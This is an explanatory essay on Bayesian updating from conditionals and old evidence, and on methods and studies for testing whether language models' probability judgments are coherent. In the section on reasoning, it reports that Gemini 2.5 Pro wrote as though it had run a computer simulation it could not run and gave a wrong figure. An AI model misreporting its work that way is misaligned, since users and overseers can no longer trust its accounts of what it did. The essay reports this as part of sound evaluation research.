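They test this on a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost in a region with four equal parts, two in Red Territory and two in Blue. One part of each territory belongs to Second Company. A radio message tells her that if she is in Red Territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in Second Company's area. Most people think this tells her nothing about which territory she is in, and the method also leaves her credence in Red at 0.5. Swapping P and Q in the formula gives the more familiar version of the divergence, which lowers her credence to about 0.47.

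In other cases, a conditional should change confidence in its antecedent. Eva and colleagues imagine Lena, a scientist who learns that one of her theories makes an experimental result much more likely than she had calculated. If she expects that result, she should become more confident in the theory. If she strongly expects the opposite, she should become less confident, much as Maya did. If she has no view about the result, she has no reason to change her confidence. They therefore add a rule that confidence in A should rise if the prior credence in B is above one half, fall if it is below, and stay the same if it is exactly one half.

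Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, show that the added rule fails. They accept that Eva and colleagues can handle the ski trip when the conditional is certain, but they change the story so that a pass makes the trip only 99% likely. Harry thought a trip unlikely beforehand, so the rule now requires him to become less confident that Sue passed, whatever she bought. In another example, Bob knows that his friend Laura regularly performs a rain dance, and he hears that she will do one tomorrow if it is sunny. Since he already expected a dance, the rule requires him to become more confident that it will be sunny. Günther and Trpin also object that the rule gives only the direction of the change in A, not its size.

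Stephan Hartmann, who helped devise the method, has also criticised a version of it. In *How to Revise Beliefs from Conditionals*, Hartmann and Hahn (2021) used the familiar form of the divergence and gradually strengthened the link between Sue's exam and the trip. Harry's confidence that she passed first rose and then fell, which they consider unreasonable. They suggest that a person who learns "if A, then B" should instead raise the probability of "A and B". This removes the reversal, but with no other evidence it always makes A more probable, so someone who hears "if that story is true, I'm the Pope" would have to become more confident in the story.

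The critics have a strong case against any rule that uses only the credences in A and B. Lena and Bob both learn a conditional whose second half they already expected, but only Lena should become more confident of the first half. The cases differ in why the conditional holds. Lena's theory predicts the result, whereas Laura's dancing is a response to the weather and is no evidence about it. This is not an objection to conditioning itself. *Learning conditionals* (2024) defends conditioning against a rival rule from the philosopher Justin Khoo, and argues that the norms governing what people may assert and believe can replace Khoo's rule.

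### Old evidence

Discovering an implication can also raise confidence, as when Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the oddity in Mercury's orbit. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour used this case against Bayesians. Einstein was already almost certain of the oddity, so conditioning on it would have barely changed his confidence in the theory. The standard Bayesian account therefore seems to imply that evidence scientists already have can't support a new theory.

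Garber replies that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory (H) entails the orbit (E). Standard theory can't represent that discovery, because it assumes logical omniscience. Garber instead uses probability as a "hand-held calculator" for one problem at a time. The user enters only the statements that matter to the problem, and "H entails E" can be one of them. It is treated as a single unit with its own credence, whatever its logical structure. Garber adds one rule, that anyone certain of both H and "H entails E" must also be certain of E.

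His numerical example takes E as certain and divides the remaining possibilities like this:

| | H entails E | H does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

On discovering the entailment, the scientist keeps only the first column. Confidence in H goes from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

This is consistent with the proof that learning "A implies B" never raises confidence in A, because the two results are about different statements. E is certain, so "not H, or E" is certain too, and learning it would leave the scientist's confidence in H at 0.4. "H entails E" is a stronger statement about a logical connection, which the scientist can be unsure of while being sure of E. The two statements also have different consequences if they are false. If "not H, or E" is false, H must be true, because the statement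 fails only when H is true and E is false. If H doesn't entail E, H may well be false, and in Garber's example learning this would lower confidence in H to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17.

Learning of the entailment raises confidence in H whenever the entailment is more likely if H is true than if H is false. In the table those probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. A physicist could have good reason for such a difference, expecting the true theory of gravity to give the right orbit for Mercury and most false theories to give a wrong one. There may be no difference in other cases, such as Garber's example of a hypothesis in biology paired with Kepler's laws of planetary motion. A theorist who designs a theory to fit a known fact also gains no confidence from the entailment, because they knew from the beginning that the theory entailed the fact.

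Garber's approach covers absurd consequences as well. By his added rule, "H is true and entails E" can't be more probable than E, and so

$$P(H \mid H \text{ entails } E) \leq \frac{P(E)}{P(H \text{ entails } E)}$$

If Maya gave the entailment a credence of 0.2 before doing her arithmetic, and gave one in a million to having a trillion ancestors, her credence in the claim could be at most five in a million afterwards. If someone starts with a credence of 0.4 in both H and the entailment, as in the table, the discovery must lower their confidence in H when their credence in E is below 0.16. Above 0.16, the discovery could raise or lower it.

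Garber also considered a simpler proposal, which he traces to the statistician I. J. Good. A person who discovers that H entails E sets P(E|H) to 1 and then adjusts other credences until they are coherent again. This doesn't determine whether confidence in H should rise, fall or stay the same, because the person can restore coherence in any of these ways. It also fails in Einstein's case, where P(E|H) was already 1.

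Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's cannot solve the problem of old evidence and that standard Bayesian theory can. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that later versions, in which the theory explains the old evidence without entailing it, are either unsound or poorly motivated. Glymour replied to Garber that the interesting question is what kind of connection between theory and evidence matters, and that degrees of belief add little to the answer. He has a point, because although Garber proves that coherent credences can rise when someone discovers an entailment, he can also construct coherent credences that fall or stay the same, and he admits that he found no illuminating general account of when a rise is reasonable. His result shows that Einstein's reaction is consistent with probability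 theory, but it would take an argument about physics to show that Einstein was right to react that way.

### Credences before a proof

Garber doesn't explain where a starting credence such as 0.4 in "H entails E" should come from. Mathematicians often face this problem. Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, entails Zhang's result. Garrabrant and colleagues were therefore tempted to become more confident in the conjecture, but probability theory gave them no way to calculate how much more, since a coherent reasoner would have been certain of Zhang's theorem before he proved it.

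Logical induction is a proposed standard for credences in mathematical statements. It describes a market that sells a share in every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the market's credence. A slow theorem prover publishes one proof after another. The market is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast computer program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. "Reasonably fast" means that the time the program needs each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. Ordinary coherence requires that no bookmaker can guarantee a profit, while logical induction requires protection only from bookmakers with limited computing time.

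Discovering an implication affects prices much as Maya's arithmetic affected her. Suppose A sells for 50 cents and B for 10 cents, and the theorem prover then shows that A implies B. A trader can sell a share in A and buy one in B, as the bookmaker did with the beagle and dog tickets, and guarantee a profit of at least 40 cents. A trader could repeat this for as long as A stayed clearly more expensive than B, so in a logical inductor either the price of A must fall or the price of B must rise, though the standard doesn't dictate which.

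A theorem's price can also be high before the theorem is proved. If a fast program can list an endless series of theorems, the price of each new one approaches $1, even when the theorem prover won't reach it for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved formulas kept turning out to be correct. If there is no pattern a fast program can exploit, prices settle at the observed frequency, so "the nth digit of π is a 7" sells for about 10 cents when n is large.

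Discovering an implication can lower confidence in a claim, but a good reasoner shouldn't expect it to do so on average. In a logical inductor, the current price of a statement comes to match the market's estimate of its later price. In Garber's example, the scientist has a 40% chance of finding the entailment, which raises their confidence to 0.75, and a 60% chance of finding that there isn't one, which lowers it to about 0.17. The average is 0.4, their original confidence. Anyone who expects to become less confident in a claim after working out its implications should already be less confident in it.

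In the long run, a logical inductor assigns complete certainty only to what its theorem prover can prove. But *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, a forum post, proves that no coherent rule can do this for every set of assumptions a reasoner might condition on. The proof adds assumptions one at a time, each shifting the odds on a statement that remains undecided. Together, the infinitely many assumptions force a credence of 0 or 1 that no proof supports. One commenter replied that a good rule needn't handle every infinite collection of assumptions, including those that no computer program could list.

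Logical induction is also far from practical. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the standard, but it uses its resources inefficiently, and most of its guarantees concern what happens eventually rather than after any particular proof. They say it is unclear whether logical inductors make good use of old evidence, so we can't yet use the theory to calculate how much more confident Einstein should have become in 1915.

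## How can a real drop in a model's confidence be told from a measurement error?

A drop in confidence is probably real if it is larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same question, and if adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length doesn't cause a similar drop. Even then, the drop may come from the method used to measure the model's confidence. Two methods applied to the same model can give results that violate the same rule of probability in opposite directions, so an experiment needs to control for the method as well as for the added sentence.

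### An update check, step by step

An update check starts with a claim H and a second claim E that H strictly entails. Suppose a model reads, "Priya took a morning train out of Barcelona. She has friends in Lyon, Marseille and Geneva." H is "Priya will sleep in Lyon tonight", and E is "Priya will sleep in France tonight". Lyon is in France, so H can't be true unless E is.

The model also has to accept the entailment, because otherwise a drop may reflect only missing knowledge of where Lyon is. In a separate conversation, the experimenter asks whether anyone who sleeps in Lyon must be sleeping in France, and discards the item if the model answers no. Asking this alongside the other questions could reveal the implication to the model, and a change in confidence might then come from that rather than from learning that E is true.

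The experimenter then opens a fresh conversation and asks how likely H is. In another fresh conversation, they add E as an established fact and ask the same question in the same words. Jhang kept the two questions apart like this, which prevents a model from seeing its first answer and sticking to it. Fresh conversations also keep out unrelated earlier text, which might itself change the answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) treats ordinary reading and research, as well as deliberate persuasion, as possible causes of a shift in belief.

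The score is the size of any fall:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\ \text{before} - \text{after})$$

In an invented example, a model answers 35%, 40%, 40%, 45% and 40% in five conversations without E, and 25%, 30%, 30%, 35% and 30% in five with E. The averages are 0.40 and 0.30, so the score is 0.10. If the model's credence in E was 0.80 at the start, its credence in H should have risen to 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50, so its final answer is 0.20 too low. The score is only half of that error. A model that ignored E and stayed at 0.40 would score zero, even though its credence should also have risen to 0.50.

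Chance also biases the score upwards, because every rise counts as zero and so random rises can't cancel random falls. When Jhang put identical questions to three models twice, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. If the second answer is as likely to be higher as lower, the models would score half of these figures with no new information, or roughly 5, 4 and 1 points. A 10-point fall between two single answers from Qwen3-8B would therefore be very weak evidence of a real drop. Averaging five answers on each side would cut the typical random difference to about 4 points.

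### How each readout can fail

Models' stated confidence bunches near certainty. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them give their confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the stated figures were 95% or higher. If a model says 95% both before and after learning E, the measured change is zero even if its credence changed. Cacioli leaves open that the models represent uncertainty, because their average confidence was lower on harder questions, but the prompt did not bring out most of that information. Replacing the percentage with ten verbal categories reduced five of the models from 59–76% correct answers to under 5%.

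Jhang had more success asking for five estimates, each with a weight, and averaging them. The share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) dropped from 30% to 4% in Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 5% in OLMo-2-7B. But confidence fell more often after sentences that should have raised it, up from 14% to 34% of cases in Qwen3-8B and from 17% to 41% in OLMo-2-7B. Many sentences that hadn't changed the single estimate did change the average, some in the wrong direction. Changing the question format alone could therefore more than double the apparent rate of violations.

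Token probabilities avoid round numbers, but they depend on wording. The usual method takes the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word and calculates

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

This works only if the model was likely to begin its answer with one of those words. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which re-scores models' answers in fresh conversations, couldn't use a similar true-or-false readout for one model because that model's chat format left almost no probability on the relevant words. Some researchers instead measure the probability of a whole sentence, but *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a sentence becomes more probable once it has appeared in the prompt, even if it is false. "Priya will sleep in Lyon tonight" (H) shares most of its words with "Priya will sleep in France tonight" (E), so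 supplying E might raise the probability of H as a piece of text even if the model's credence in H fell.

Treating the frequency of a model's sampled answers as its credence assumes that the two are equal, which Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call "sampling faithfulness" in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. This assumption could easily be false. A sensible person with credence 0.4 that Priya will sleep in Lyon, if allowed only "yes" or "no", would say "no" every time. Their frequency of "yes" would stay at 0 if their credence fell to 0.3, but a fall in credence from 0.55 to 0.45 would take it from 1 to 0. Sampling is also imprecise: with the 16 samples per question that Matta and colleagues used, a frequency near one half has a standard error of about 0.125. The advantage of sampling is that it uses the whole scale. It revealed breaches of the entailment rule on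 31% of questions, most of which did not show in the same model's stated numbers because those stayed near 100%.

A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but researchers usually train it on statements they have already labelled true or false. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to read the probe's output as the model's own belief. A probe might also learn some other property that the true statements in its training set share, such as familiar wording. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes work in which probes could partly separate right answers from wrong ones where stated confidence did little better than chance. The activations evidently hold useful information that stated confidence leaves out, but the model may not use it when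 judging a claim.

### Controls

Each of these controls changes one thing about the check on Priya.

| Control | Example | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | Ask about Lyon again and add nothing | Random variation |
| Paraphrase | "Lyon is where Priya will spend the night" | A reaction to particular words |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Priya will read a novel tonight" | A reaction to any added text |
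| Negated consequence | "Priya will not sleep in France tonight" | Failure to use what the sentence means |
| Supposition | "Suppose Priya will sleep in France tonight" | Doubts about the statement or its source |
| Room to rise | Start with H near 0.4 and E well below 1 | Ceiling effects |

Rewording a claim can change a model's measured confidence by more than the size of many supposed violations. Matta and colleagues found that sampling frequencies differed by an average of 0.163 between two wordings of the same fact. Repeating the same prompt helps show how much of such a change is random. Yamin and colleagues asked for medical probabilities with a standard prompt and with one that described how the answers would be graded. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, changing the prompt made about as much difference as repeating the standard one. For Llama-4 Scout it made much more, so a drop in that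 model's confidence might come from the wording alone.

The irrelevant sentence matters because added text can lower confidence by itself. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave models science questions with evidence that belonged to other questions. Average stated confidence fell from 0.851 to 0.714 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.925 to 0.861 for GPT-4o. These figures measure confidence in whichever answer the model gave, and some answers changed (GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67% to 53%), so they aren't update-check scores. An update check should name H in every question so that the confidence always refers to the same claim. Other changes of context can raise confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models were, on average, more confident in the same partial solutions in the altered contexts than in the baseline condition.

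If the model correctly interprets the statement that a consequence of H is false, and treats it as true, its confidence in H should drop to almost zero. If its confidence instead drops from 0.40 to 0.30 whether the added sentence is "Priya will sleep in France" or "Priya won't sleep in France", the model is probably reacting to the mention of France, or to the extra sentence, rather than to what the sentence means.

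In the exam example, the teacher's choice of the word "some" was itself evidence. A model might likewise treat a sentence's inclusion in its prompt as a clue, or treat the sentence as unreliable. The wording "Suppose E" addresses this problem by requesting P(H|E) without asserting E. If confidence rises when E is supposed but falls when E is asserted, the likely cause is how the model treats the assertion. If confidence falls in both cases, treating the source as unreliable can't be the whole explanation.

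Adding "suppose" to a question can itself change a model's answer, however. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two systems that answer questions with probabilities instead of text. Each sorted user requests into 150 types, either directly or in two stages, with second-stage questions that began "Assuming the input belongs to". The two-stage method lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Joy warns that a model may interpret the two kinds of question differently, and that claims about its internal beliefs would need further evidence.

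A model that starts at 100% confidence in a claim can only stay there or fall, so any random change looks like a violation. Items where E is already almost certain are also uninformative, because the correct rise in confidence is too small to detect. On these items, the check can't distinguish a model that follows the rule from one that ignores E.

### Ten questions about each item

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) shows how much these precautions matter. Its checks were static, meaning the models learned nothing between questions, but any update check uses the same readouts. The study compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, on 160 items. In 100 of these, the system judged whether one sentence made another definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. In the other 60, it judged whether passages from a medical paper supported answering a research question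 "yes" or "no", or left the answer uncertain.

Exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For the medical items, the labels were "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive". Li and colleagues asked three questions about each label. For "affirmative", they asked whether the label was affirmative, whether it was not affirmative, and whether it was either negative or inconclusive. Their tenth question was which label applied. We can check whether the answers are consistent without knowing the right label. For instance, the probabilities of "affirmative" and "not affirmative" must add up to 1.

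To find out how far random variation alone could push such a sum from 1, they asked Jev everything twice. If s₁ and s₂ are its two answers to "is it affirmative?", and n₁ and n₂ its two answers to "is it not affirmative?", the noise floor is the average over all pairs of

$$\frac{|(s_1 - s_2) + (n_1 - n_2)|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Dividing by √2 is necessary because the difference between two noisy readings varies √2 times as much as one reading. The result estimates the average error a coherent system would show if its answers varied as much as Jev's.

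| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | Qwen3.8-27B, stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Noise floor | 0.013 | 0.006 | Not measured |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| "Yes" to both questions (of 480 pairs) | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both questions (of 480 pairs) | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's errors are about five times its noise floor, so random variation can't explain them. The two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B conflict, which a researcher using only one of them could not have noticed. Its token probabilities suggest that it tends to reject both a statement and its negation, but its stated numbers suggest a slight tendency to accept both. At least one readout must be measuring the model's credences wrongly, unless the credences change with the format of the answer.

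Li and colleagues then looked for other explanations of the gap between Jev and the token probabilities. A system that answers near 0 or 1 can look coherent because it has less room for error, so they compared only the 253 pairs on which the two gave similar probabilities to the plain statement. The average errors were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen3.8-27B. They also tried leaving out labels such as "not negative", since double negatives might confuse a model, and the gap widened, with errors of 0.057 for Jev and 0.385 for Qwen3.8-27B.

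The ten questions also include entailments. "The label is negative" entails "the label is not affirmative", so it can't be the more probable of the two. Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities did so in 14.5%. The violations averaged only 0.013 and 0.033, counting zero where the rule held. Both did much better here than on negation, mostly because the entailment rule is easier to satisfy. Coherent answers average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for "not" statements. The token probabilities for the "not" statements were 0.17 too low on average, but they were still usually higher than those for the single labels. A badly distorted readout can therefore pass most static checks of entailment.

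Two of the questions, "not affirmative" and "either negative or inconclusive", are true in exactly the same cases, so each entails the other. Yet both systems gave the "either" wording a lower probability on average, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities. This is the reverse of the unpacking effect that psychologists report in people. The average absolute difference between Jev's answers to the two wordings was 0.060, almost as large as its error on negation. Li and colleagues had no paraphrase control, and they accept that some of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording.

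### What a violation refutes

A violation means that the model's credences are incoherent, the readout is unfaithful, or both. Matta and colleagues suggest narrowing this down with paraphrases. If the violation appears in every wording, they attribute it to the model's beliefs. That doesn't follow, because a readout can be both stable and wrong. Stated numbers that stay near 100%, for example, hardly change with paraphrasing. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities also barely changed on repetition, yet by that measure the model rejected both halves of 196 pairs.

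Passing a test has a similar limit. Yamin and colleagues compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions. They describe passing their tests as closer to failing to disprove the reported belief than to proving that the model holds it.

Controls are still worthwhile because they can make a violation stronger evidence against coherence. Suppose a researcher assigns a probability of 0.5 to the model being coherent and, independently, 0.5 to the readout being faithful. A violation rules out the case where both are true, which had a probability of 0.25. If a violation is equally likely in the three remaining cases, the researcher's credence that the model is coherent falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. If good controls had first raised their credence in the readout to 0.9, the same violation would lower their credence in the model's coherence to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. It would stay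 above zero as long as they had any doubt about the readout, because a violation shows only that the model is incoherent, the readout is unfaithful, or both.

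## Do models rate a claim as more likely than what it implies?

Yes, and they do it most often when researchers ask about the claim and its consequence in separate chats. Recent models that can see their own earlier answers rarely make the mistake. Published violation rates run from about 5% to over 50%, but they aren't directly comparable because some studies ignore small gaps while others count every one, and in one study the claim doesn't always entail its supposed consequence.

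### What a violation rules out

The static check tests whether a model gives a claim (H) a higher credence than its consequence (E). Filbry and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct how likely it was that Nvidia's share price would close below $130 on any day in 2026 (H). In a separate chat, they asked the same about $140 (E). Any close below $130 is also below $140, but the model gave H 60% and E only 30%.

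The model would lose at least 30 cents on the pair of bets from the beagle example, and $1.30 if the lowest close fell between the two thresholds.

The model also can't update on E by conditioning from these credences. Conditioning divides P(H) by P(E), which here gives 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, and no credence can be higher than 1. The model would first have to correct its starting credences, and the laws of probability don't determine which of the two to change. The smallest corrections make them equal, for instance by lowering P(H) to 0.3. But then the ratio is exactly 1, so learning of a close below $140 would make the model certain of a close below $130. A sensible correction therefore has to make P(H) lower than P(E), even though coherence allows them to be equal.

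Researchers need both the static check and the update check, because a model can fail either one and pass the other. Qwen would pass the update check despite failing the static one if its confidence in H rose from 60% to 70% after it learned E. Another model might pass the static check with a coherent 30% for H and 60% for E, then fail the update check by dropping to 20% on H after learning E.

### Writing the question pairs

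Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2023 for evaluating models when nobody yet knows the right answers. They put one-sentence forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and found inconsistencies even on simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into an automated test with ten checks. Of these, "Consequence" is the static check for entailment.

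They took some questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had models write others from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the tested models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. For each original question, GPT-4o then wrote a second question whose answer had to be "yes" if the answer to the original was "yes".

Another call to GPT-4o filtered the pairs, with instructions to reject any whose second question needed an extra assumption, meant the same as the first, or was merely vaguer. In one example from the instructions, "at least 50 percent of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" doesn't entail that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents, because the world's population might shrink. In an acceptable pair, the first question defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people and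 the second as more than 10.

The filter is imperfect because the same instructions give "a computer can receive emails" and "a computer is connected to the internet" as a valid pair, even though a computer can receive email over an office network with no internet connection. If GPT-4o followed that example, it would have let some near-entailments through. A coherent forecaster can rate the "consequence" in such a pair as slightly less likely than the claim.

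### The arbitrage metric

A trader who can bet at fixed prices can repeat a winning pair of bets forever. Even a one-point violation then yields unlimited profit, so profit can't measure how large a violation is. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p receives ln(p/p₀) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) dollars if it is false, where a negative amount is a payment. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee.

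In the Nvidia example, the best strategy is to move both prices to 0.445. If both statements are true, the trader receives

$$\ln\frac{0.445}{0.60} + \ln\frac{0.445}{0.30} \approx 0.095$$

and if both are false,

$$\ln\frac{0.555}{0.40} + \ln\frac{0.555}{0.70} \approx 0.095$$

If only E is true, the trader makes about 72 cents. The guaranteed profit is the smallest of these, 9.5 cents. For any pair in which H has the higher price, the formula is

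$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{P(H)P(E)} + \sqrt{(1-P(H))(1-P(E))}\right)$$

Paleka and colleagues derive this for two wordings of the same question. It also applies when H entails E, because the one extra possibility, E without H, only increases the trader's profit. The profit is zero when H isn't priced above E.

They count a pair as a failure if the guaranteed profit is at least one cent. The table applies that threshold to several invented pairs.

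| Credence in the claim | Credence in the consequence | Guaranteed profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | Pass |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.003 | Pass |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.010 | Fail, just |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.016 | Fail |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.095 | Fail |

The test is designed to pass a five-point gap in the middle of the scale and fail a four-point gap near the bottom, because going from 1% to 5% makes an event five times as likely, while going from 50% to 55% makes it only 1.1 times as likely. Fluri and colleagues mostly used measures that treated equal gaps the same wherever they fell on the scale.

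### What the 2024 models did

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, failed the Consequence check on 27% of pairs from the forecasting sites and 18% of those from the news. GPT-4o-mini, which had to answer with only a number, failed on 10% of the news pairs. On 300 pairs about events up to 2028, GPT-4o failed on 7% after writing out its reasoning.

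The o1-mini violation rates may reflect sensitivity to wording more than mistakes about entailment. The same model failed on 56% of site questions and 53% of news questions in a test that only required it to give two wordings of one question the same probability. If the consequences were hardly more likely than the claims, about half of such failures would put the claim above its consequence. That would produce violation rates of about 28% and 27% even if the model made no logical mistakes. Wording would explain less if most of the consequences were much more likely than the claims.

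Paleka and colleagues compared each model's violations with its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts. A positive correlation means that less consistent models also tended to be less accurate. For the Consequence check, the correlation was 0.51 on the site questions and 0.21 on the news questions. Errors on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, correlated slightly more strongly with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. None of these figures is precise, because the comparison included fewer than 15 forecasters.

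A check on conditional probabilities correlated much more strongly with the Brier score, at 0.92 and 0.71. It multiplies the probability of one event by the probability of a second event given the first, and compares the result with the probability of both. The Consequence check is probably less informative because it is easy to pass. A forecaster that gives every claim a probability of 50% passes it without using any information about the claims. Paleka and colleagues also found that adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the checks didn't reliably make them more accurate.

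### Two-step questions

Matta and colleagues applied the static check to factual questions instead of forecasts. They used MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need two facts, such as "Where was the composer of *Carmen* born?" (an invented example). The first step is to identify the composer, Georges Bizet, and the second is to find his birthplace. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking answered the full question 16 times and the second step 16 times with the correct first answer supplied, as in "Where was Georges Bizet born?" Its confidence in each case was the share of the 16 answers that matched the most common one.

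Matta and colleagues reason that anyone who answers the full question correctly must also get the second step right, so confidence in the full answer shouldn't be higher than confidence in the second step. The model's samples broke this rule on 31.0% of questions, while its stated confidence, which stayed near 100%, broke it on only 4.9%.

The entailment can fail if the model gets the first step wrong, though they say it holds "by construction". Suppose the model thinks that Manuel de Falla composed *Carmen*. Asked where the composer of *Carmen* was born, it answers "Cádiz", Falla's birthplace, in 12 of 16 samples, for a confidence of 0.75. Asked where Bizet was born, it answers "Paris" in 10 of 16, or 0.625. The study would count a violation, but "the composer of *Carmen* was born in Cádiz" doesn't entail "Bizet was born in Paris". Someone who is wrong about the composer can coherently hold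 both credences.

The problem remains even if both final answers are "Paris". Suppose a model is split evenly between Bizet and Charles Gounod as the composer, and has credence 0.6 that Bizet was born in Paris and 0.9 that Gounod was. Its credence that the composer was born in Paris should be

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.75$$

which is higher than its 0.6 for Bizet. The entailment holds only for a model that is already certain of the first step.

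It's unclear how many such cases the dataset contains, and the 31.0% figure doesn't separate them from real violations. An appendix makes the comparison less clear by describing the pairs as the full question and its first step. A correct answer to the full question wouldn't entail a correct first step either, since a model can reach the right birthplace from the wrong composer. A cleaner design would compare "Bizet composed *Carmen* and was born in Paris" with "Bizet was born in Paris", because the first statement always entails the second.

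Chance also inflates the violation rate, as it does in an update check. With 16 samples per question, a model with a steady 0.8 chance of giving its main answer to each question would appear to break the rule about 41% of the time. If the chances were 0.7 for the full question and 0.8 for the second step, which satisfies the rule, the model would still appear to break it about 19% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise doesn't explain the violations, because taking more samples made some of them larger, but the result they cite comes from their test of paraphrases, not entailment.

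They report rates from 14% to 40% for five other models. The standard errors imply that each rate is based on only about 14 to 40 questions, too few to rank the models. The study also does not show that Qwen is incoherent on nearly a third of questions.

### One chat or several

Filbry and colleagues avoided the entailment problem by using numerical thresholds, as in the Nvidia example. For each of ten topics, they asked about six thresholds, each harder to meet than the last. For one topic, they asked whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 90%, 92%, 93%, 95%, 96% or 98% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A model violated the rule if it gave any harder threshold a higher probability than an easier one. They also tested negations and reworded questions, with ten scenarios each, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B.

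When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced a violation in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions followed one another in a single chat, violations fell sharply for all three models. Across the 30 scenarios, Gemini's rate was 10%, and Gemma had one violation.

The rate across chats is high partly because the test is strict. Filbry and colleagues count a gap of any size, reasoning that a bookmaker can raise the stakes until even a tiny one is costly. Six thresholds give five neighbouring pairs, and a series fails if any pair is reversed. If random variation reversed each pair 15% of the time, independently, 56% of series would fail. Noise alone is a less convincing explanation for the largest gaps, such as Qwen's 30 points on Nvidia.

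Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules but don't keep one set of credences from chat to chat. The results fit that explanation, but they don't show that a model has a settled set of credences within a chat. Each threshold was harder to meet than the one before, so a model could pass by never giving a higher probability than in its last answer. It could have produced an equally orderly list if it had started at 40% instead of 70%. Coherence within a chat is still valuable to someone using the model, but it doesn't ensure that answers from different chats will be consistent.

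### Does reasoning help?

Gemini and Gemma reasoned before answering, while Qwen-2.5-32B is not a reasoning model. Comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in age, size and training. Filbry and colleagues did switch reasoning on and off in a different set of tests, in which models had to update on evidence.

One of these, ProteinWorld, uses made-up classes of protein. The prompt gives the starting probability of each class, the range of measurements to expect from it, and the result of an experiment. In one case with four equally likely classes, the correct probability of the class Xylocorein after the experiment was 0.967. Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. On the simple version of the test, models without reasoning gave the true class a final probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian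 program did. With reasoning, they came much closer, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program.

Reasoning wasn't enough when the calculation had no exact formula. In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that it needed a computer simulation, which it couldn't run. It wrote as though it had run one and gave one class a probability of 0.847, when the correct figure was about 0.261. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266. Reasoning and tools therefore help a model calculate the consequences of numbers in its prompt. These tests don't show whether they also help it give matching forecasts in separate chats.

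### A stricter rule on newer models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on the law of total probability, the weighted-average rule from the exam example. The rule applies to any set of possible situations.

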